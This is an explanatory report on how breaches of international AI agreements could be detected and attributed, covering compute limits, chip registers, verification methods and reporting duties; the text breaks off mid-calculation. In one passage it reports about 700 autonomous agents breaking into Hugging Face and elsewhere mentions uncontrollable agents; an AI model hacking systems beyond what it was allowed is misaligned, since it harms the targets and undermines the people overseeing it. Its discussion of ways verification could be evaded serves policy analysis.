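# Attributing breaches of international AI agreements to developers and states

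## What a breach is and what it takes to attribute one

An international AI agreement is a set of rules that states accept on how they and the companies under their jurisdiction may build or use artificial intelligence. A breach is an act or omission that breaks one of those rules. To attribute a breach is to establish which site, which organisation, and which state, if any, is responsible. Arms controllers have long had to attribute breaches, but AI complicates the task. The work is done in data centres that look like any others, private companies do most of it, customers can rent the machines from another continent, and anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it at almost no cost.

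As of December 2026, no binding treaty limits how much computing anyone may use to develop an AI model, so nobody has yet had to investigate a breach of such a limit. So far there are political understandings between the United States and China, a voluntary accord among American companies, a European-led convention on human rights, and various proposals.

### What an agreement could limit

Many proposals focus on training, in which a developer (an organisation that trains AI models) uses data and computing power to produce a model. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it uses, and a rule would cap the total for one run. Other rules could govern who may own the chips, how many may be kept in one place without monitoring, and what owners must report. A rule could also depend on what a model can do, such as guide a novice through making a pathogen,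 regardless of how little computing went into it. States could also promise not to use AI for cyber or biological attacks, and to stop people on their territory from doing so.

Investigators start from different evidence for each kind of breach. Finding an undeclared stock of chips usually means finding the building that holds it. For training runs, the evidence is partly arithmetic. If N chips each perform r useful operations a second for t seconds, the total is N × r × t. An H100, the Nvidia chip commonly used as a yardstick, performs very roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so a thousand of them reach 10^24 FLOP in about a month. A forbidden capability comes to light when somebody tests the finished model, perhaps long after training ended and far from where it happened. With misuse, investigators start from the harm, such as a crippled hospital network or an unexplained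 outbreak, and have to work backwards.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is one of the fullest drafts of such an agreement. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, and contains a treaty text with commentary. The treaty aims to keep anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until they can do so safely. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, approve and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller ones alone. The upper threshold is low by industry standards; DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as much computation. The coalition would also restrict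 some research. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep more computing capacity together than that of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the rate given above, 16 H100s would need some five years to reach the upper threshold but less than three weeks to reach the lower one. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their proposal does not exist.

### Detection and attribution

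Several parties can be involved in one training run. The developer designs it. A cloud provider owns chips and rents them out. The customer is whoever signs the rental contract, which may be the developer, a subsidiary, or a reseller with its own clients. The host state is where the chips are located, and each company's home state is where it has its headquarters or legal seat. One firm can fill several of these roles, as Google does when it trains models on its own chips. A smaller developer may own no chips, in which case another party holds the record of what the developer did with the chips it used.

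Detection means finding that a breach has probably happened, whoever committed it. It can succeed where attribution fails. Suppose that a verifier, the state or international body that checks compliance, tests a model that anyone can download and concludes that no permitted training run could have produced it. The verifier has detected a breach but does not know which site, company or country was responsible. In other cases, inspectors may know who would be responsible for a breach, because they are inspecting a known company's data centre, but be unable to show that the training run there exceeded the limit. A remedy for one problem may do nothing for the other. More satellites might find more data centres without revealing who rents them. A register of chips helps with both problems because it ties a machine to an owner.

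Attribution takes three steps. The investigator first uses technical evidence, such as power readings, network addresses and usage logs, to tie the breach to a site or an account, such as a data centre, a rack of chips or a login at a cloud provider. The second step is to identify the organisation that controlled the site or account at the time, for which contracts, payments and staff records are more useful than technical evidence. The third is to establish any link to a state, which requires knowing whether a government ordered the act, paid for it, knew of it and let it go on, or had no idea. International law treats those possibilities differently, and a state may be held responsible for carelessness even where the act was not its own.

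Attribution becomes less certain with each step from the site to the company to the state. Suppose investigators are 90 per cent sure of the site, 80 per cent sure of the company if they have the right site, and 50 per cent sure that its government gave the order if they have the right company. Their confidence in the whole account is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 36 per cent. These figures are invented, but a government can easily be nearly certain about the site and still more likely wrong than right about the state responsible.

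AI complicates the search for the organisation responsible, because the one that made a model may have no connection to the one that used it. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that China's rules give regulators an identifiable company to hold to account when it offers a service to the public. The rules work less well for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because the original developer has little power to control or withdraw the copies. If someone uses such a copy in an attack, investigators may be able to identify the model's developer but not the attacker.

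### How attribution fails

Sometimes investigators never find the source. Someone may upload a model to a file-sharing site under a false name, or an attack may come through a chain of hijacked computers that investigators can trace only as far as one whose owner noticed nothing.

In other cases, investigators know which site was used but not who used it. A provider's logs might show that 2,000 H100s ran continuously for two months, enough for roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP, but the customer on the contract might be a reseller with poor records or a shell company that no longer exists. Thieves may also have taken over an honest customer's account. In each case, even a truthful provider may be unable to identify the user.

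Investigators may know which company was responsible without knowing what part its government played. The United States and China had a dispute of this kind in September 2026, though over conduct that no treaty between them forbids. Three US agencies, among them the National Security Agency (NSA), accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by distillation, which means using one model's outputs to help train another. The agencies added that this was likely done with "Chinese government awareness", and China rejected the accusation as groundless, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Even with the NSA's ability to collect intelligence, the agencies claimed in that statement only that the Chinese government likely knew about the campaigns, not that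 it ordered or ran them.

Evidence may also fit several parties equally well, or somebody may have planted it. A forger could supply clues such as comments in a particular language, a server in a rival's country, or a type of chip that dozens of firms own. A party that wants an agreement to collapse, or wants its competitor under sanctions, has a motive to plant them. More evidence does not always help, because a forger who knows what analysts look for may leave the most complete trail they find.

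Autonomous AI agents, which carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, raise a further doubt about intent. In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had broken into websites, so the company responsible was known. But if the target had been a foreign government, it would have wanted to know whether anyone intended the attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who thought it unclear how Beijing or Washington could assure the other, in a similar case, that no deliberate attack was under way.

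### A hypothetical case

In a hypothetical case, a company from state A rents chips in a data centre in state B from a provider based in state C. All three states belong to an agreement that limits the size of training runs, and the verifier finds that a run above the limit took place in that data centre.

State B can send inspectors into the building and read its electricity meters, but it may know nothing about the customers. The provider has the contract, payment records and usage logs, and State C's courts are probably best placed to make it hand them over. State A has the firm's offices and engineers, and any correspondence between the firm and A's government, so no one has all the evidence. Each state also has an excuse. B can say that it only supplied land and power, C that its company rented out machines as it does every day, and A that its government did not know what one of its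 firms was doing abroad.

Small changes in the facts would produce the failures already described. If the company rented through a reseller in a fourth country, the provider may not know that A is involved. If the company claims that somebody stole its credentials, the site and the account are still certain, but it is no longer certain which organisation was responsible. If A's government owns a fifth of the company, the other parties will suspect that the government ordered the breach, but a shareholding doesn't prove that. If a rival of A had broken into the provider's systems, it could have forged the logs that point to A's company.

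This arrangement is common. CNA's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* reports that on 16 November 2026 the United States tightened restrictions meant to keep Chinese companies from reaching advanced American chips through data centres abroad. China never accepted these American export controls, so getting round them does not breach an agreement in the sense used here. They do show that governments already struggle to police arrangements with a customer in one country, chips in another and a supplier from a third.

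### Agreements and talks as of December 2026

So far, the United States and China have mostly agreed to talk. During Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the two presidents agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In New York on 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and proposed to Vice Premier He Lifeng that the two sides notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. China did not publicly endorse the idea at the time. Controls on chip exports, the most contentious part of the technology rivalry, were outside the proposed talks, the US Trade Representative said in Khaama Press' *US Proposes AI Security Hotline With China Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*.

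Within a week, the proposal became a shared commitment of sorts. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, the White House issued a fact sheet announcing a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and an agreement to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (quoted in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), also includes both the dialogue and the channel.

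The only ways either government could breach this seem to be refusing to talk or never setting up the channel. The published statements do not limit what anyone may build or do with AI, and they do not define an incident. Stephen Wu, an investment manager quoted in The Straits Times, asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count, and who would be at each end of the line. The statements also do not address incidents of unknown origin, which is odd given the threats Bessent wants the channel to handle. According to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*, he listed uncontrollable autonomous agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state actors. In many such cases, neither government would know the source at the time of the call. The channel might still be useful then, because a government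 can report an incident without accusing anyone.

More announcements followed in November, but little written text. On the 10th, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the 19th, and a day later Trump told reporters they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that nobody announced what the guardrails would look like, when negotiators would work them out or how they would apply. Bessent also described an understanding that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes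 this understanding. An accuser who relied on it would therefore first have to prove that the rule exists.

Presidents Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

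Six American companies have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump published on 29 September 2026. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The one-page accord describes four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. The monitoring should ensure, among other things, that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.

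The accord sets no consequences for a breach, as MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026) reported, and it would be hard to say what counts as one. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which writes enforceable security agreements with companies, examined the wording. In the central sentence, the companies "believe" that each of them "should" adopt the controls, and no lawyer could show that a company had broken that. The closing lines, reproduced in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, are firmer, and in them the companies declare themselves "committed to doing this". But there is no common auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord*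 notes, so two auditors could look at the same conduct and disagree on whether the company had kept its word.

The accord has no provision for an unknown violator. It starts from the belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which helps only once someone knows whose technology was involved. Some of the firms best placed to find out have not signed. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Their companies are two of the largest cloud providers, and a cloud provider would hold the usage logs in the A-B-C case.

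The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, differs from both in being legally binding on the states that ratify it. Those states undertake to keep activities involving AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention does not limit training or regulate chips. It excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. A state would normally breach it by failing to adopt or maintain the measures it promised. Parties report to a conference of all the parties and settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. The convention has no procedure for tracing an unknown wrongdoer, though in a sense this matters less than it would in a compute treaty, because the duty rests on a named state from the beginning. A state that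 never regulated its developers could be in breach whoever caused the harm.

### Acting without a name

The MIRI draft goes much further than any of these texts, but it is also weak against a violator nobody can identify. Scher and colleagues rely on verification to find covert violations and on enforcement to deal with overt ones. In their outline, once the coalition finds a rogue actor working on superintelligence, it uses diplomacy and sanctions and, if necessary, disrupts the project. They concede that a covert, state-backed project inside the agreement could defeat it. They also foresee leaders weighing that risk against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A breach that everyone believed had happened but nobody could attribute would push leaders towards abandoning the agreement, since every party would be under suspicion and have a reason to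 stop complying.

People disagree about whether the violator must be named before the other parties act. Those who want a name first argue that sanctions or sabotage against an innocent state would be unjust and could start a conflict, and that planting evidence would become worthwhile if suspicion were enough to trigger them. Those who would act sooner argue that a large training run takes weeks or months and an investigation across three jurisdictions may well take longer, by which time someone would have the finished model. They disagree partly because they have different actions in mind. Sanctions on a state depend on the last and least certain step of attribution, while shutting down chips in another state for two weeks requires only knowing the site, and asking every party to open its records requires no suspect. But a shutdown costs money and an inspection exposes secrets, and the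 parties affected may have done nothing wrong.

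## Tracking every large group of chips so that a breach has a known owner

Naming a violator is hard partly because the search usually starts after the breach. States could instead register an owner for every large group of chips beforehand, and make that owner account for what the chips do. Researchers at MIRI, the University of Oxford and RAND, an American policy institute, have worked on how to do this. They write mainly about verification and much less about blame, but their methods, if they worked, would settle most questions of blame in advance. A forbidden training run on registered chips would have taken place at a known site with a known operator. If the chips were missing from the register, their last recorded owner would have to explain where they went.

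### Registering the chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), compares chips with other things a verifier could track. Electricity has too many other uses, and datasets and algorithms take up so little space that inspectors could hardly search for them. High-end AI chips have fewer other uses, and the quantities that matter are large enough to fill buildings.

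AI chips also come from very few suppliers. Nvidia designs the vast majority of them, according to Scher and colleagues, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the advanced processors inside them. Only ASML, a Dutch firm, makes the most advanced machines for printing such processors. China is starting to develop its own supply chain, which an agreement would also have to cover. In an earlier MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) favour tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret data centres. A hidden data centre may be hard to find, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites.

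The MIRI draft treaty would create a register of every large group of chips. Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, each state would have to move every group of chips above the 16-H100 limit into declared facilities. Each state would also have to give the treaty's technical body a list of the chips' locations, types, quantities and serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. Anyone who wanted to move chips would need to give 14 days' notice and obtain approval. A broken chip would count as a working one until the technical body had certified its destruction. Companies could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. New chips would be monitored from the factory until they were installed in a declared facility.

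Under the draft, many training runs would also have a known owner before they begin. For any run in the range that needs approval, the state concerned would have to hand over the training code, the data and an estimate of the total computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing.

A register is only a set of declarations, and a state planning a breach would make false ones. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight.

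### What a verifier would have to establish

Baker and colleagues divide the checking into four tasks. The verifier has to confirm that:

- operators really did the jobs they declared;
- those jobs complied with the rules;
- known data centres did no large jobs that nobody declared;
- nobody has a large group of chips outside the register.

If all four are true, no large breach can have happened, except one made up of several small ones. A large breach here means one that uses thousands of high-end chips for months.

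How much work investigators have left would depend on which point failed. If a declared job turns out to be forbidden, or never happened as described, the operator who declared it is responsible. If a known data centre ran an undeclared job, investigators know the site and the operator but may still need to find the customer. A hidden data centre is much harder to attribute. Even after someone finds the building, its apparent owner may be a front, and investigators have to trace the real one through the chips' sales records.

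A violator can also choose the method least likely to be detected. Suppose the verifier would catch 95 per cent of false declarations and 90 per cent of undeclared jobs at known sites, but only 30 per cent of hidden data centres. A state that wanted to avoid detection would build a hidden data centre, so the verifier's chance of catching it would be about 30 per cent. Baker and colleagues make this point about detection, but it applies even more strongly to attribution, because the register is least useful for identifying the owner of a hidden data centre.

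*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), lists an asymmetric burden of proof among the main challenges for verification. A company can show that it ran a safety test by producing the record, but to show that it never ran a forbidden training job, it has to account for everything its chips did. The report also describes a trade-off between transparency and security, since the records that would clear a company may contain the models and methods its competitors most want to steal. Harack and colleagues still think verification may be workable.

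Baker and colleagues would handle the secrecy problem by running the verifier's tests inside a sealed computing environment. The company's data would go in, and only a short answer, such as "pass" or "fail", would come out. Both sides would have to trust the equipment, which is one of the hardest conditions to meet.

### From the chip to the person who gave the order

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks, three based on equipment and three on people. A full version of any one layer could in principle cover all four tasks, so a violator would have to defeat several independent checks. The two kinds of layer contribute differently to attribution, because the equipment identifies machines and jobs, while people may be able to say who ordered them.

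On-chip security is the most precise of the equipment layers. Secure boot allows a chip to start only with approved system software, and a secret key inside the chip lets it sign records. A signed record could show that a particular chip produced a particular model from particular code and data. Investigators could then look up the chip's owner in the register. But the record could not show whether an engineer started the job on his own initiative or on instructions from his employer or a minister.

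Network taps are separate devices that sample the data passing between chips or servers. The verifier checks the samples for traffic that the declared jobs do not explain. *If you can't trust then verify*, a forum post, describes a simple arrangement for checking a model in use. The operator keeps the data on site, and the verifier gets only a digital fingerprint of each output. Thousands of times a day, the verifier picks an output and asks the operator to prove how the machine produced it. The verifier could trace a mismatch to the group of machines and, through the register, to the operator, but could trace it to the customer only if the operator kept good records.

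Analog sensors measure physical quantities such as electricity use and temperature. They show when certain machines were busy and roughly how busy they were, but little about the purpose. Baker and colleagues would therefore add a second check, in which the verifier reruns randomly chosen pieces of a declared job on its own trusted chips to see whether the results match. Together, the two checks would identify the site and hours of unexplained activity.

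To trace a breach from the operator to whoever ordered it, investigators would mostly depend on the other three layers: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues list the people who would know about each kind of violation. Every list includes the company or government officials who deliberated on, ordered or coordinated the violation. A hidden data centre would involve many more people, such as builders, guards, chip suppliers and accountants. Large AI projects have also had many contributors. OpenAI credited 287 people for GPT-4, Meta credited 529 for Llama 3, and Google credited 1,254 for Gemini.

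A whistleblower programme would try to make it safe for such people to talk. Since a government might be watching its engineers' phones and computers, Baker and colleagues suggest that companies regularly send relevant employees to an office the verifier controls. All visits would last equally long, so the employer could not tell who had reported something. Interviews work on people who would never volunteer information, because a group that has agreed on a false story may tell it inconsistently. Intelligence agencies can use informants and intercepted messages without the suspected state's cooperation. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work.

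People disagree about how far to rely on whistleblowers and interviews. Scher and Thiergart expect both to be effective and note their long record in other fields. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of that report describes whistleblowers a little more cautiously, as a source of additional verification. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective all three personnel layers would be, since a state could entrust a breach to a few loyal people and tell no one else. They add that AI may reduce the number of engineers a project needs, which would leave fewer potential witnesses.

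A signed record from a secure chip is hard to dispute. If a witness says that a ministry ordered the run, the ministry can call him a liar even if he is telling the truth, and an intelligence agency may refuse to show other states how it knows who gave the order. To identify the customer behind a rental contract, Baker and colleagues would rely mostly on requiring cloud providers and host governments to report what they see.

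### Compute accounting

Compute accounting is a way of finding undeclared jobs at a known data centre. The verifier estimates how much computation the chips could have done, subtracts the declared jobs and looks at what is left over:

capacity = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips achieve on useful work. Chips rarely get close to their peak because they spend time waiting for data.

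A hypothetical data centre runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days. Each H100 has a peak speed of 989 TFLOP/s, or 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second, at 16-bit precision, a common number format in training. At 50 per cent utilisation, the data centre's capacity for the month is 10,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.5 × 2,592,000 seconds, or about 1.28 × 10^25 FLOP. If the operator has declared jobs that add up to 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP, then 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP is unaccounted for. That is about a tenth of the month's capacity, and it would be enough for a training run above the upper limit in the MIRI draft.

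The verifier would know at once which building and operator to ask about, but not whether a breach had happened, because the remainder depends heavily on the assumed utilisation. The remainder almost disappears at 45 per cent utilisation and doubles to 2.6 × 10^24 at 55 per cent. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation can be anywhere from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the job, the hardware and the programmers' skill, and that there is no simple way to measure it. Developers also sometimes repeat a calculation because that is quicker than storing the result, and the repeats use capacity without adding to the declared total.

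They outline three ways of narrowing the uncertainty:

- **Counting active hours.** The verifier counts the hours during which chips were running and works out how many the declared jobs should have needed if the operator ran them efficiently. In the example, the chips were active for 7.2 million chip-hours and the declared jobs explain about 6.5 million.
- **Measuring electricity.** The verifier estimates the number of operations from the power the chips drew, which requires knowing how many operations they get out of each unit of energy for that kind of job.
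- **Comparing patterns.** Each job should produce its own pattern of power use and data traffic over time. The verifier checks whether the measured patterns fit the declared jobs.

With the first two methods, the verifier has to assume high efficiency, because an operator that did better than a low estimate would have spare capacity that nobody counted. But under that assumption, an honest operator with mediocre engineers will look guilty. Suppose the verifier in the example assumes 50 per cent efficiency and the operator manages only 35. The operator could declare every job truthfully and still explain only 70 per cent of its chip-hours. The missing 30 per cent would be equivalent to 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly four times the forbidden amount.

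Baker and colleagues suggest using realistic estimates instead of very high ones, and helping operators to run their chips more efficiently. They acknowledge that this help would transfer technology, which rival states may not want to give each other.

False alarms become a bigger problem as the system grows. If a verifier checked 1,000 data centres every month and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them, it would have 120 false alarms a year. If there were also one real breach, it would look much the same at first. The register would identify the operator in all 121 cases, but the parties would still have to find out which operator had broken the agreement. Baker and colleagues would begin with requests for clarification and keep more demanding steps for later.

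### The smallest group worth tracking

The same formula shows why Scher and colleagues chose such a low limit for chips outside monitored facilities. The rough estimate that 16 H100s would need five years to reach the draft's upper threshold of 10^24 FLOP assumed about 40 per cent utilisation. At 50 per cent, the chips perform 16 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.5, or 7.9 × 10^15, operations a second. They would reach the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about 15 days and the upper one in about four years. Scher and colleagues give 7.3 days and two years because they assume 8-bit numbers, which double the chips' speed. The draft counts each 8-bit operation in full, so these shorter times are the safer guide for a developer who trains with 8-bit numbers.

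A larger group needs proportionally less time. The table uses 16-bit precision and 50 per cent utilisation.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | How easily a verifier could find the group, according to Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 minutes | 6 hours | Easily |
| 10,000 | 34 minutes | 2.3 days | Probably fairly easily |
| 1,000 | 6 hours | 23 days | Unclear |
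| 100 | 2.3 days | 8 months | With difficulty below this size |
| 16 | 15 days | 4 years | Likely to be challenging |

The groups of chips that matter most are also the easiest to find. Ten thousand H100s draw about seven megawatts before cooling, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate sites of that size. A group of around 1,000 chips might escape notice, and it could finish a forbidden training run in little more than three weeks.

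The less often the verifier checks, the smaller the groups of chips it has to track. States would update the MIRI register every 90 days, and about 260 H100s could reach the upper threshold in that time. To allow itself a full year to notice, the verifier would have to track groups of about 64. A limit of 16 looks stricter than necessary in both cases, but better algorithms would shrink the margin. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. After two more years at that rate, 16 chips could do what takes 144 now, and a little later they would match the group of 260. This is one reason the draft also restricts research into better algorithms.

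The limit of 16 doesn't prevent breaches at the lower threshold, because somebody with unregistered chips could exceed 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks without the approval the draft requires. Scher and colleagues accept this because models of that size have so far seemed harmless. But some breaches of the approval rule would have no registered owner, however well the register worked.

The RAND layers are also poorly suited to the MIRI limits. Two thousand H100s running for two months are near the bottom of what Baker and colleagues call large-scale, yet they perform several times the 10^24 operations at which the MIRI ban begins. Baker and colleagues warn that methods based on sampling and approximation may be unable to tell small violations from noise. An agreement with that limit would therefore need either more precise checks than they describe or inspectors in a great many buildings.

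### Chips the register would miss

Many chips would already be untracked when an agreement took effect. Scher and colleagues roughly estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even 1 per cent of the lower figure, or 1,000 chips, would be enough to reach the upper threshold in 23 days.

Sales records may not show who ends up with smuggled chips. The manufacturer knows the first buyer, and perhaps the distributor knows the second, but after that the trail may lead to a company that sold the chips for cash and closed. Investigators could then name a smuggler without knowing who trained the model. Scher and colleagues would compare several years of manufacturers' and distributors' records with what owners declare. They would also have police infiltrate smuggling networks and would pay owners to bring their chips into monitored facilities. These methods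 should work reasonably well against private traders, but they depend on the local government and do little good if that government is hiding the chips itself. For that case, the draft relies on foreign intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections.

A location check could reveal that a registered chip had left its declared site. Scher and Thiergart describe two kinds. In the first, inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras. In the second, a chip answers signals from servers around the world, and the time each reply takes shows roughly where the chip is. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. That may be enough to show that a chip is in the wrong country, but it won't identify the building or the person using it. The chip signs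 its replies with a secret key, and a thief who copied the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

Insecure keys could undermine all evidence that comes from chips. Baker and colleagues report that researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the protections of leading manufacturers. In 2024, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities across its own security technologies and those of its competitor AMD. Manufacturers can correct some faults with new software, but usually not those in the hardware itself, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. China and the United States would also each have reason to distrust chips designed in the other country. If somebody could forge a chip's signed records, the register might provide seemingly strong evidence against an innocent owner, which would be worse than missing a breach.

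Separate devices such as network taps and sensors avoid some of these problems. Engineers could design them for security alone, both sides could examine them, and a data centre could add some of them to the chips it already has. But the best network taps would require changes to the equipment that connects the chips, and fine-grained measurement could require millions of sensors.

Training spread over many sites is a more basic difficulty. Scher and Thiergart warn that data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run. Each might be registered to a different owner in a different country, and none would have done enough computation to break the limit alone. The verifier would know who operated each data centre, but no operator would be the obvious violator, and some might have rented out machines without knowing what the others were doing.

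The MIRI draft partly addresses this by counting chips as one group if they are in the same place, are linked by fast connections or work on the same job. Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting the data that can pass in and out of a set of, say, 128 chips. The limit would be high enough for a finished model to answer text questions but too low for the constant exchange of data that training requires. Baker and colleagues think that tracking each chip from factory to destruction, together with whistleblowers, could still work if the sites were fairly small. If developers learned to train on thousands of ordinary consumer machines, the verification layers that depend on AI chips would not be much use, and verifiers would have to rely on the number of people involved.

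### What existed by late 2026

The methods that need no new technology could be used soonest. Inspectors could start counting chips as soon as states let them into the buildings. Governments already run whistleblower programmes in finance and other industries, and intelligence agencies need nobody's permission to look for data centres. Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can often make up for missing technology, though it requires more from the states that have to grant it.

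Parts of the equipment also exist. By mid-2025, Nvidia, Huawei, Google and the British chip designer Graphcore had introduced or announced versions of Confidential Computing, which lets a chip process data without exposing it to the other party. The UK's AI Security Institute had used such technology to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined. Developers had also published a limited version of software that lets chips certify how they produced a result. Baker and colleagues, who report these examples, still expected capable attackers to get through existing protections. A cooperative test between a company and a friendly government is little evidence of how the technology would perform against a state determined to cheat.

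Location checks were further from ready. Scher and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that current chips had no firmware (built-in control software) for tracking them, and that owners could decline an update that added it. They expected on-chip controls that could withstand a competent state to take another two to five years to develop, so they would be ready around the end of 2027 at the earliest. Secure new chips would then have to replace the old ones, unless engineers could retrofit the old ones. Until then, an agreement that required proof of location would have to rely on in-person inspections.

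Amodo was still building other tools in 2026. Its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* lists claims that these tools might support, such as that a data centre is running a model which passed certain tests, or that a training run follows agreed code and data. Because some tools can verify only one kind of claim, Amodo asked companies and governments which claims mattered most. Engineers therefore have to guess what the rules will be, while governments may hesitate to adopt rules that nobody can yet check.

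There is interest in China too. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, Dong argues that well-designed systems can keep tamper-evident records of which model someone ran and what it did. Dong writes that cryptography can already prove such facts to outsiders without revealing the model's parameters or data. Dong sounds more optimistic than Scher and Thiergart, who thought the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research, but the two positions are compatible because it is much easier to prove that one machine ran one model than to prove that no machine in the country ran a forbidden one.

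The Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) on 24 November 2026. The paper starts from past cooperation and considers how to turn broad aims into concrete claims that somebody can check. It discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, with mechanisms that vary in maturity. According to the paper, finding arrangements that both countries would accept will take further research, testing and contact with officials and industry.

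Their paper also considers how the two countries could develop verification technology that both trust. The RAND and MIRI reports raise the same issue, which matters especially when a verifier accuses somebody. An American sensor might convince Washington that a Chinese data centre had broken the rules, but Beijing could reply that the Americans had rigged the sensor to give that result. That would be harder to argue if engineers from both countries had designed and tested it together. IFP, an American think tank, has recommended that Washington use its new AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

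## Making host states and cloud providers answerable in advance

Even with trusted sensors, investigators may never learn who ordered a forbidden training run. An agreement could rely less on identifying the violator by deciding in advance who must answer for a breach. Whoever owned the chips, or governed the territory where they were located, would have a duty to detect and report the breach. If they failed, the other parties could hold them accountable for that failure, even if nobody found the violator.

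British traffic law works in a similar way. A speed camera identifies a car but not always its driver, so the registered keeper has to name the driver. Failing to do so is a separate offence, unless the keeper did not know who was driving and could not reasonably have found out. The police need not prove that the keeper was driving.

### The reporting rule

Baker and colleagues briefly outline a rule of this kind for AI, as a possible way to decide whether a cloud provider or its customer is to blame, and whether a government backed a company's breach. A provider or host state is closer to the machines than an international verifier, so given good channels of communication, the parties could reasonably expect it to notice a breach first and report it. If it didn't, that would suggest it was complicit, whereas a report would suggest that the reported party was complicit.

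In the A-B-C case, A's company exceeds the training limit on chips that it rents in B from C's provider. If the provider reports the run, suspicion falls on the company. If the provider stays silent and B's officials report the run, suspicion falls on the provider too. If the verifier has to find the run itself, both the provider and B's government have to explain why they didn't report it, and they can't excuse themselves by saying that they only supplied land, power or machines. The rule as Baker and colleagues describe it leaves out state A, which has no chips to watch. But A's government may know more about the company's plans than anyone else, so an agreement would probably have to give it a duty of its own.

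How much silence proves depends on what an honest provider could have seen. Suppose there is one chance in ten that a provider is helping the violator, and that a provider which is helping stays silent 95 per cent of the time. An honest provider with a good view of its customers misses the breach, and so stays silent, 10 per cent of the time. Once the provider has stayed silent, the probability that it was complicit is:

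(0.1 × 0.95) ÷ (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 51 per cent

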